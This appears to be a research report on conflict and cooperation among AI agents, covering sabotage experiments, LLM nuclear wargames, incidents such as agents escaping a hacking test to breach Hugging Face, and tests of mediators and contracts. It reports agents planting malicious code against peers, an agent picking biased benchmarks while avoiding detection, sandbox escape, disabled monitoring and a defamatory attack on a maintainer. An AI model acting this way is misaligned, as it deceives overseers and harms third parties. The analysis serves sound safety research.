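Truces became possible when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in the shared files or in the notes attached to their changes. In many of these episodes they explained the clash, apologised for the sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

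An agent that removed its malicious code as part of these apologies also gave up its advantage. Anthropic suspects that the more successful models were better at considering how others would see their actions and respond, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. Anthropic didn't test this explanation separately.

The set-up made peace easier than it would be between rival firms. All three agents worked on the same program, so they shared a record of changes and a place to leave messages. They also had reason to think they were on the same side. A Mythos Preview agent that considered revoking the others' access worried that this might harm "real colleagues". The retailer's agent has no such reason to spare the shipping firm's agent, and no one person is in charge of both, although the owner of the computing service could take that role.

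A truce also depends on agents believing each other's explanations, and some models are easy to deceive. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85 percent of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. An agent that can't spot a liar might drop its defences in response to a false apology.

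### A contest that the principals never agreed to

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by measuring how well the program ran in each language and letting the winner keep the program. In one case, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully, giving up what their users had asked for.

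The contest ended the conflict with little loss and gave everyone a rule to accept, as arbitration did in Iceland. But Icelanders in a dispute agreed to arbitration, while these users had no say in whether to hold a contest or how to judge it. If the retailer's agent agreed to run stock counts only when the shipping firm had no jobs waiting, the conflict over the queue would end, but the retailer might have no stock figures. A principal could prevent this by stating in advance what its agent may concede and what it must refer back.

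### Wargames with language models

Wargames let agents go further and attack each other with armies and nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early one. Eight agents, all built on the same model, each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear strikes, and could send each other messages. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

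Each action changed an escalation score: −2 for a peaceful step, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. In the scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Countries built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. The four models with safety training rarely used nuclear weapons (at most about 0.2 percent of their actions), but GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

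These results show escalation more clearly than retaliation. In the scenario without an initial attack, the countries escalated on the first day, before there was anything to retaliate against. Posturing also raised the escalation score, even though it harmed no one. Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and note that some countries had conflicting goals from the start, which could have encouraged the agents to fight.

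### A nuclear crisis between two models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and recorded their reasoning in much more detail. Two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, confronted each other in seven crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six matches against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

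Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint and a ceasefire proposal. The mildest action models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

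Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats or strikes. They de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 such acts, and after only 18 percent of acts at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike. These figures alone don't show that nuclear threats provoke escalation, because opponents might have backed down just as rarely after milder acts.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe. The side that suffered the accident knew what had happened, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of matches. These accidents were execution errors, in the terms used for the prisoner's dilemma.

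Under the theory of contrition, the side at fault should admit the error and accept a response. The models could have done this in their public statements, but in the examples Payne quotes, they considered how the accident had changed their reputation. GPT-5.2 saw an opportunity because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Gemini decided to use the same impression to keep territory. Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, but in another match it worried that an accident had shown that it was reluctant to escalate on purpose.

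These examples suggest that a victim has reason to doubt a claim of accident even when it is true, because the side that caused the accident may already be exploiting it. An agent that wants its rival to believe its claim should admit the error before taking any further advantage of it.

The simulation also helped accidents cause lasting distrust. Models normally saw only the opponent's last five turns, but a separate record kept betrayals for longer. It counted a nuclear-level action as a betrayal if it went far beyond what the opponent had announced, and the betrayal's weight fell by about 15 percent each turn. An accident could create the same gap between announcement and action as a deliberate deception, so it could stay on record as a betrayal for ten turns or more.

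All-out nuclear war happened three times in the tournament, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those two matches and several limited strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* fairly objects that Payne's totals for model behaviour include these accidental acts. The simulation's accidents only make matters worse, which may still be realistic for software. Since every match allowed accidents, the tournament can't show how much they contributed.

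### Did the rules make the models aggressive?

Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, while the models in Payne's matches never proposed a ceasefire. The models were different, but differences in the rules could also explain much of the contrast.

In Payne's simulation, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. Each action had a hidden value: 0 for sending all forces back, −15 for proposing a ceasefire and 80 for a full-scale conventional assault. A side that proposed a ceasefire during such an assault was therefore 95 points behind its attacker, and lost more territory than if it had sent its forces back and been 80 points behind. The rules did not require the other side to answer a concession with one of its own.

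The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one crisis, the models were told that allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. The models may have refused to concede simply because they understood the game. Payne suggests two other explanations: training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

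Deadlines seem to have mattered too. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline matches only about 3 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's most severe action in a typical match was moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and threatening cities when there was one. This fits the theory that players are more tempted to defect as the end of a game approaches. But the crises with deadlines also tended to describe greater dangers, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. A firm that tests its agent only on tasks with plenty of time could miss how it behaves under a tight deadline.

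Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, call Payne's work thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. They think models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that the cause may be the objective the game gives its players.

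League and Dawson ran a wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red's explicit objective was to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

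This is weak evidence because each version was run only a few times. League and Dawson acknowledge that their game also differed from Payne's by letting players describe their moves instead of choosing from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objective and the move format separately. Researchers could add a version without accidents and another in which a neutral observer confirms the accidents.

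If objectives do cause escalation, agents that work for firms are at risk of it, because they nearly always have an objective. The retailer's agent resembles Red in the third version more than in the first two, since it is instructed to get the stock count done. But Anthropic's agents also had explicit and incompatible objectives, and with Mythos 5 they nearly always made peace. So agents with objectives can still reach a truce, at least when they can ask a person to resolve the clash.

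### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation in a wargame like Rivera and colleagues' by changing only the model's instructions and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. They used a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
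|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Adding about 50 words of advice on how conflicts escalate | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning how to pursue goals without provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowering the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lowering the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Writing down de-escalation strategies before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

General advice did little, but having the agents write about de-escalation before each decision more than halved the score and eliminated nuclear strikes. A firm could easily do the same by requiring its agent to write how it might calm a dispute before it cancels anyone's jobs. The countries still became more aggressive over time. With the most effective instruction, the score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

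The effect of temperature may not carry over to other models. A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more consistently, which helps if that action is peaceful but could make things worse if it is an attack.

The larger gap in this evidence is that all eight countries received the same calming instruction. Elbaum and Panter didn't test one restrained country among seven unrestrained ones, and they didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals. A country that gave way to every attack would count as a success under their score. In Payne's matches without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its opponents exploited this. The deterrence view predicts this result, but the territory rule would have put a restrained model at a disadvantage in any case.

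### How often a model changes its answer

A wargame may turn out differently when researchers rerun it, so a few runs can mislead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models' answers vary. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country faced the decision and how the text described the danger. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 versions five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

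In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of the time. They chose an actual strike less than 2 percent of the time. When a model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

This instability is a problem for Payne's comparisons between models. Each pair played only six matches, spread over different crises, so often only one match shows how two models behave in a given crisis. If the outcome depends on a few unstable decisions, a rerun could make a model known as aggressive appear restrained.

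A low rate per decision can also add up. Payne's matches lasted about 16 turns on average, or 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 97 percent of matches that long would include at least one. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but an agent that acts thousands of times a day and retaliates wrongly once in a thousand decisions will still start disputes regularly.

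The country a model advised affected its choices more than the description of the danger did. On average, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not raise it significantly for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because the countries' real nuclear policies also differ. The result suggests that telling a commercial agent whom it represents could change how readily it retaliates.

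The benchmark consists of single questions with fixed answer choices, and nobody responds to the model's choice. It can show how a model might begin a conflict but not how it would behave after several rounds of retaliation. The fixed choices may also keep models from giving some conciliatory answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation, which is close to tit-for-tat.

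### Opponents built on other models

Anthropic used three copies of one model in every episode, and Rivera and colleagues used eight in every run. Payne's matches suggest that these results may not carry over to agents from different firms, because one crisis, in which allies were watching both sides, ended very differently depending on which models played.

| Players | Most severe action | Length of match |
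|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude Sonnet 4 | Nuclear attack on a military base | 19 turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 3 Flash | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 mostly kept the peace for the longest match the rules allowed, but in a different crisis, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fought to a decisive result in seven turns. When Anthropic let copies of a model talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment. Copies seem to make outcomes more extreme, in either direction, because no player behaves differently enough to change the course of events.

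*Emergence World* (2026) placed agents in a simulated town where they could threaten, punch and steal from each other and set fire to buildings. In a town populated by Grok models, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim immediately hit back. Within 90 minutes a third agent had robbed the victim, and the victim responded with threats. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules, and chains of retaliation continued for the whole run.

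In a town populated only by Claude models, an agent named Kade took 1,826 actions without breaking a rule. Kade then lived in a town with several kinds of model, where an agent built on Gemini Flash set 56 fires. After this agent had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened it once. Kade's record in the first town would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour in the second, although one threat was a very mild response to losing its home twice. This is a single case, and another run might have gone differently.

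Running more copies of one model won't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Firms that want to know how their agents will behave towards unfamiliar agents need to test them against other developers' models, including aggressive ones.

### Conflicts without a past or a future

Players in these simulations had little reason to care about what happened after the conflict. All of Payne's matches produced a winner, and 86 percent ended in a decisive victory before time ran out. A side that won decisively never had to trade with its opponent, compensate it or fear its revenge. The shipping firm's agent can't end its conflict with such a victory. If it locks the retailer out tonight, both firms will still need the queue tomorrow, and the retailer can complain to the platform, sue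 or take its deliveries elsewhere.

This difference probably makes the wargames too pessimistic about firms that deal with each other regularly, though they may be more accurate for disposable agents that will never meet again. In theory, such agents have no reason to forgive, yet most of the Mythos 5 agents made peace. Four hours leaves time for many rounds of sabotage, so a truce may still have been worthwhile. The agents may also have been trained to refer such conflicts to a person, whatever the incentives.

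The agents also started with no history with each other, so they had neither grudges from earlier disputes nor a record of kept promises. Each of Anthropic's episodes ended after four hours, so none shows whether a truce would have held if the same three users had sent new agents to the same program the next morning.

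## Incidents and disputes among deployed systems

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a full retaliation spiral between AI agents of rival principals. Disputes among deployed agents could still reveal behavior that four-hour experiments can't, because these agents can meet the same rivals over several days. Rival firms' pricing algorithms do respond to each other in real markets, but a price cut is ordinary competition. In the closest cases, either the software wasn't retaliating or the victim didn't retaliate in turn.

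### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's bots are scripts that do repetitive work such as fixing links. In 2014 they made about 15 percent of all edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2016) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted how often one bot reverted, or undid, another's edit. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with an average of 3 for people reverting people. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that conflict can emerge even among bots that nobody designed to fight.

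Part of the gap between bots and people exists because a bot can make far more edits than a person. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker raised the more serious objection when they asked why the bots had reverted each other. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), they sorted the reverts by type. Their main results for English Wikipedia articles follow.

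| Type of revert | Share of bot-bot reverts |
|---|---|
| Updating links to the same article in other languages | 49% |
| Fixing double redirects | 45% |
| Bot fights | 1.39% |
| Unclassified | 1.07% |

A double redirect is a redirect that leads to another redirect. Suppose the page "Holland" sends readers to the article "Netherlands", and an editor renames that article "The Netherlands". A bot then points "Holland" at the new name. If the editor changes the name back, another bot points "Holland" at the old one. The second bot's edit restores an earlier version of the "Holland" page, so it counts as a revert of the first bot. But both bots are following the same rule, and each is responding to a human editor.

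A revert shows that one edit undid another, but a retaliation spiral also requires the second act to be a response to the first. One way to test this is to ask whether the second bot would have done the same thing if a person had made the first edit, and with redirects it would have. The same test applies to the shared queue. If the retailer's clean-up program cancels every job older than an hour and the shipping firm's scheduler resubmits whatever disappears, the log will look like retaliation even though neither program is designed to react to the other.

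Bots can have a real conflict without retaliating. Two bots with contradictory rules can undo each other's edits indefinitely. Forgiveness wouldn't help because neither is punishing the other, so someone has to change one of the rules.

Geiger and Halfaker say they probably missed some fights. Fights, unclassified reverts and reverts with the word "revert" in the edit summary together made up 3.5 percent of bot-bot reverts in articles across all the languages they studied, so fights seem to have been rare even on a generous count. But fights are also easy to prevent on Wikipedia. Its bots need approval, and Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the bots weren't competing and all had the same goal. The retailer's and shipping firm's agents share neither a goal nor an approval process.

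### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent retaliated against a person rather than another agent. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice (Willison, 2026) and accused him of "gatekeeping" (quoted in 404 Media).

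The agent knew who had rejected its work but seems to have misread the motive. The task was labeled "Good first issue", a label projects use for easy jobs that help newcomers learn. A rule reserving such jobs for people would have excluded any agent, so the rejection was not evidence of personal hostility.

It's less clear who was responsible. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown. The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the post. However, the operator had given the agent standing instructions to push back when people tried to intimidate it. If this account is true, nobody chose this particular retaliation, though the operator's instructions made it more likely. A person could also have played a larger part than the operator admitted. 404 Media points out that much of the activity on Moltbook,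 a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people pretending to be agents.

The agent published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down, and its account then became inactive. He had written about the attack at length but did not retaliate, and he could have done little to an agent with no reputation and an anonymous owner.

The false information about Shambaugh spread further when Ars Technica published an article on the dispute that included quotations he had never said. It later withdrew the article. Shambaugh thought another AI had invented the quotations. He had already wondered what an agent searching the internet would conclude from the story. Such an agent could find the original post and several articles repeating it, and count each as separate evidence against him.

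Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The pressure was not revenge, because the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task and hadn't harmed it.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

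The largest known case of harm across organisations began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The case shows only how a victim responds to a first harm, because the agents weren't retaliating against Hugging Face.

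| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the likely source |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

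OpenAI and Hugging Face together found the source of the break-in about nine days after it began. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. When it warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone could have meant that someone had hijacked OpenAI's computers, but a third party would have had trouble faking matching records at both companies.

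Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. These ran on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because commercial models had refused to process the attack code. The agents worked out how the attackers had got in and what they had touched, but not who had sent them.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They shut it down and fixed some of its weaknesses, but the tests resumed two days later. A firm may be the best judge of its own agents' guilt, as in-group policing assumes, but it has to notice what they are doing and take it seriously.

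### Why Hugging Face didn't strike back

Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced its stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. Its disclosure mentions no counterattack.

A counterattack on the computers that seemed to be attacking would probably have harmed bystanders, and an automatic one might have hit Hugging Face itself. The agents worked from many short-lived computing environments. They stored files in an uninvolved user's account on another service, relayed traffic through an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and sent commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

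Once the source was clear, Hugging Face had less reason to retaliate. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The firms also had a business relationship to protect. Delangue's focus on intent fits the laboratory finding that people respond mostly to what a partner meant to do. The case is weak evidence of how an agent would have responded in Hugging Face's place, because people led the response and had several days to think.

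### Amends and the lawsuit

OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility the day after it identified its agents. It helped Hugging Face investigate, gave it special access to models for cyber defence, and told the maker of the affected software about the flaws the agents had exploited. It also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

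OpenAI's own investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, worth between $4 million and $15 million, according to estimates in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). This was a cost to OpenAI, although the computing time may have come from its existing research budget. None of the money went to Hugging Face, so it wasn't restitution.

According to TechSpot, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million in computing power for developers and researchers working on cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July, though it published a detailed technical report in August.

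Part of the disagreement was over what had gone wrong. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains that a large fund makes sense if AI agents escaping by themselves is a new problem for the whole industry. If an engineer set up the test environment badly, OpenAI might owe only an apology. A price list like King Æthelberht's would avoid this argument by basing compensation on the damage instead of the cause.

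On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

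The lawsuit came four months after the intrusion, so such lawsuits could influence how companies supervise their agents but couldn't interrupt an exchange between agents. They may also affect how openly companies report incidents. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring, which gives other companies a reason to publish less. But it also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so companies that publish less also take a legal risk.

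### The Medicare breach

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

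Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems within days and soon had both evidence and an admission. Waiting about three months to tell a victim is much riskier. A victim that finds signs of a breach during that time may blame an innocent party, and one that finds nothing won't know to check its data or replace stolen passwords.

### Plans for automatic counterattacks

Governments have considered removing the delay that helped Hugging Face avoid a mistake. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the journalist James Bamford about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. Bamford's article in *Wired* describes a system that would monitor internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and automatically block the attack. Snowden said the system could also retaliate without human involvement. The public evidence for retaliation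 is his word, and it isn't known whether the NSA ever used such a system.

Snowden's main objection was misattribution. Attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia. The United States might then strike a Russian hospital, and Russia would see an unprovoked attack.

As in the model of deterrence with several suspects, a system known to retaliate would also give attackers a reason to frame others. Even if it rarely retaliated against the wrong party, the mistakes would add up, and some of the innocent parties might have automatic retaliation systems of their own.

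Automatically blocking an attack is much safer than automatically retaliating, because blocking requires no proof of guilt. On the shared queue, the retailer's agent could be allowed to protect its own jobs immediately but need a person's approval to cancel anyone else's.

### Why the public record is incomplete

These cases became public because somebody chose to describe them or looked for them. The AI Incident Database's reports on Shambaugh's case include copies of his own blog posts. OpenAI discovered only after reviewing its agents' activity that they had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there could be more when reporters asked him, according to Forlini.

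Many incidents never become public in any detail. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The Decoder reports that the research organisation METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to keep systematic records. Anthropic has said that a real deployment inspired its experiment with agents rewriting the same program, so conflicts between deployed agents may already be happening without being reported. Two firms whose agents damaged each other's work would both have reasons to settle privately.

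The absence of a recorded spiral is weak evidence that none has happened, because nobody knows what share of spirals become public. If one in ten does, the chance that twenty spirals would all stay hidden is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, and the chance for fifty is about 0.5 percent. If only one in a hundred does, even a hundred spirals would have about a 37 percent chance of all staying hidden.

The record also leaves out most cases in which an agent could have retaliated but didn't. If the retailer's agent finds its job cancelled and runs it again, nobody files an incident report, whereas an agent that publishes an attack on a stranger gets international news coverage. Counting published incidents would therefore overstate how prone agents are to retaliate. It would also understate how often spirals occur, because some conflicts go unreported, and there is no reason to expect the two errors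 to cancel out.

Better logs would help only if they included the reasons for actions as well as the actions themselves. Wikipedia keeps a public history of its edits, yet researchers still disagreed about whether its bots had been fighting.

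## Tests of mediators and contracts for agents

When two sides can't settle a dispute themselves, a third party may help. Icelandic arbitrators and Nuer go-betweens usually stepped in after somebody had died. Game theorists have designed third parties that act earlier, by changing what each side gains from doing harm. In 2026, researchers compared two of these designs on language models.

### A mediator that moves for both sides

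A delegation mediator is a program that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. It can't force anyone to take part, and the players know its rule in advance. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied such mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple rule is enough to support cooperation: cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, the players face this game.

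| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so when both delegate, neither gains by switching, which makes mutual delegation an equilibrium. A never does worse by delegating than by defecting, because the mediator defects for A whenever B doesn't delegate. A therefore needs to trust the mediator but not B. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player facing a defector gets 1 point whether it defects or delegates.

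This mediator should also handle accidental moves well. Its rule depends on who has delegated, not on earlier moves, so an error in one round doesn't affect the next. If noise flipped 5 percent of its moves and both players kept delegating, they would average about 2.95 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. An agent that mistook an error for an attack might stop delegating, but it would then get only 1 point a round and so have a reason to delegate again.

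In the table, a player who cooperates without delegating gets 0 because the mediator defects against it. On the shared queue, this rule would cancel the jobs of a peaceful firm that didn't know the mediator existed. A computing service might reasonably refuse to run such a program.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in any symmetric game, where all players have the same moves and payoffs, some mediator can make delegating an equilibrium and give the players the highest possible total payoff. Real disputes are rarely symmetric, so the researchers had a mediator learn its rule by trial and error alongside the agents. When the mediator tried only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because its aims differed from theirs or because they could exploit the agents that delegated. The researchers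 fixed this by adding constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent. The mediator had more influence when agents had to commit for several rounds at a time, but a longer commitment would leave an agent stuck with a bad mediator for longer.

### Contracts that attach payments to moves

Players who sign a contract still choose their own moves, but they agree to transfer points to each other depending on those moves. For example, the two firms could agree that an agent that defects gives the other agent 3 points.

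| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates now gets 3 points whatever the other player does, and one who defects gets 2 or 1. Any transfer above 2 points would make cooperation the better move, because 2 points is the most a player can gain by defecting. If both cooperate, neither transfers any points.

A payment of exactly 3 also leaves B with no loss to retaliate for if A defects by accident, because B still ends up with the 3 points it would have had without the accident. The payment resembles those made after a harm, except that the two sides agree on the amount beforehand.

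Someone has to collect the money, so both firms could put a deposit in escrow, where a third party holds it until the contract determines who gets it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also suggests smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money automatically when a condition is met. These work poorly when the condition is an event outside the blockchain, such as a cancelled stock count, because the program then needs a reliable source of information about it.

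### How language models used them

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators and contracts with two older ways of supporting cooperation, repeated play and reputation. It tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

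The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a three-player public goods game
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 5 and both receive the lower one, but whoever named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2

Every model met every other model in every role, and the researchers ran each combination three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

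The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. For a mediator, each agent proposed which move it should make for every possible number of delegators. For a contract, each agent proposed a payment for each move. All the agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the program picked at random among those with the most votes. Agents could still refuse to delegate, and a contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

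The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation that began with equal shares of the six models and let higher-scoring models become more common over 1,000 steps.

| | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
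| Reputation: partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation: also the history of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Mediators and contracts made a large difference, but the order of the top three mechanisms is less certain because the margins of error are 0.14 for repeated play, 0.08 for mediators and 0.04 for contracts. Each combination was run only three times, which is too few to conclude much about any particular pair of models.

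Tewolde and colleagues also prove that rational players could reach full cooperation with a mediator or a contract. The same holds for repeated play and the fuller reputation system if the game is likely enough to continue. So the gaps in the table mostly reflect how well these models found and used the cooperative solution.

### Where the weaker models failed

GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators and 0.45 with contracts. It sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The Qwen model also often failed to delegate, and both models wrote poor proposals in some games. The paper's sample prompts include a mediator that cooperates even for a lone delegator, so an agent could profit by defecting against anyone who used it.

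In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to a proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89 percent of the time. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games. But one good proposal was often enough, because the other agents usually recognised it and voted for it.

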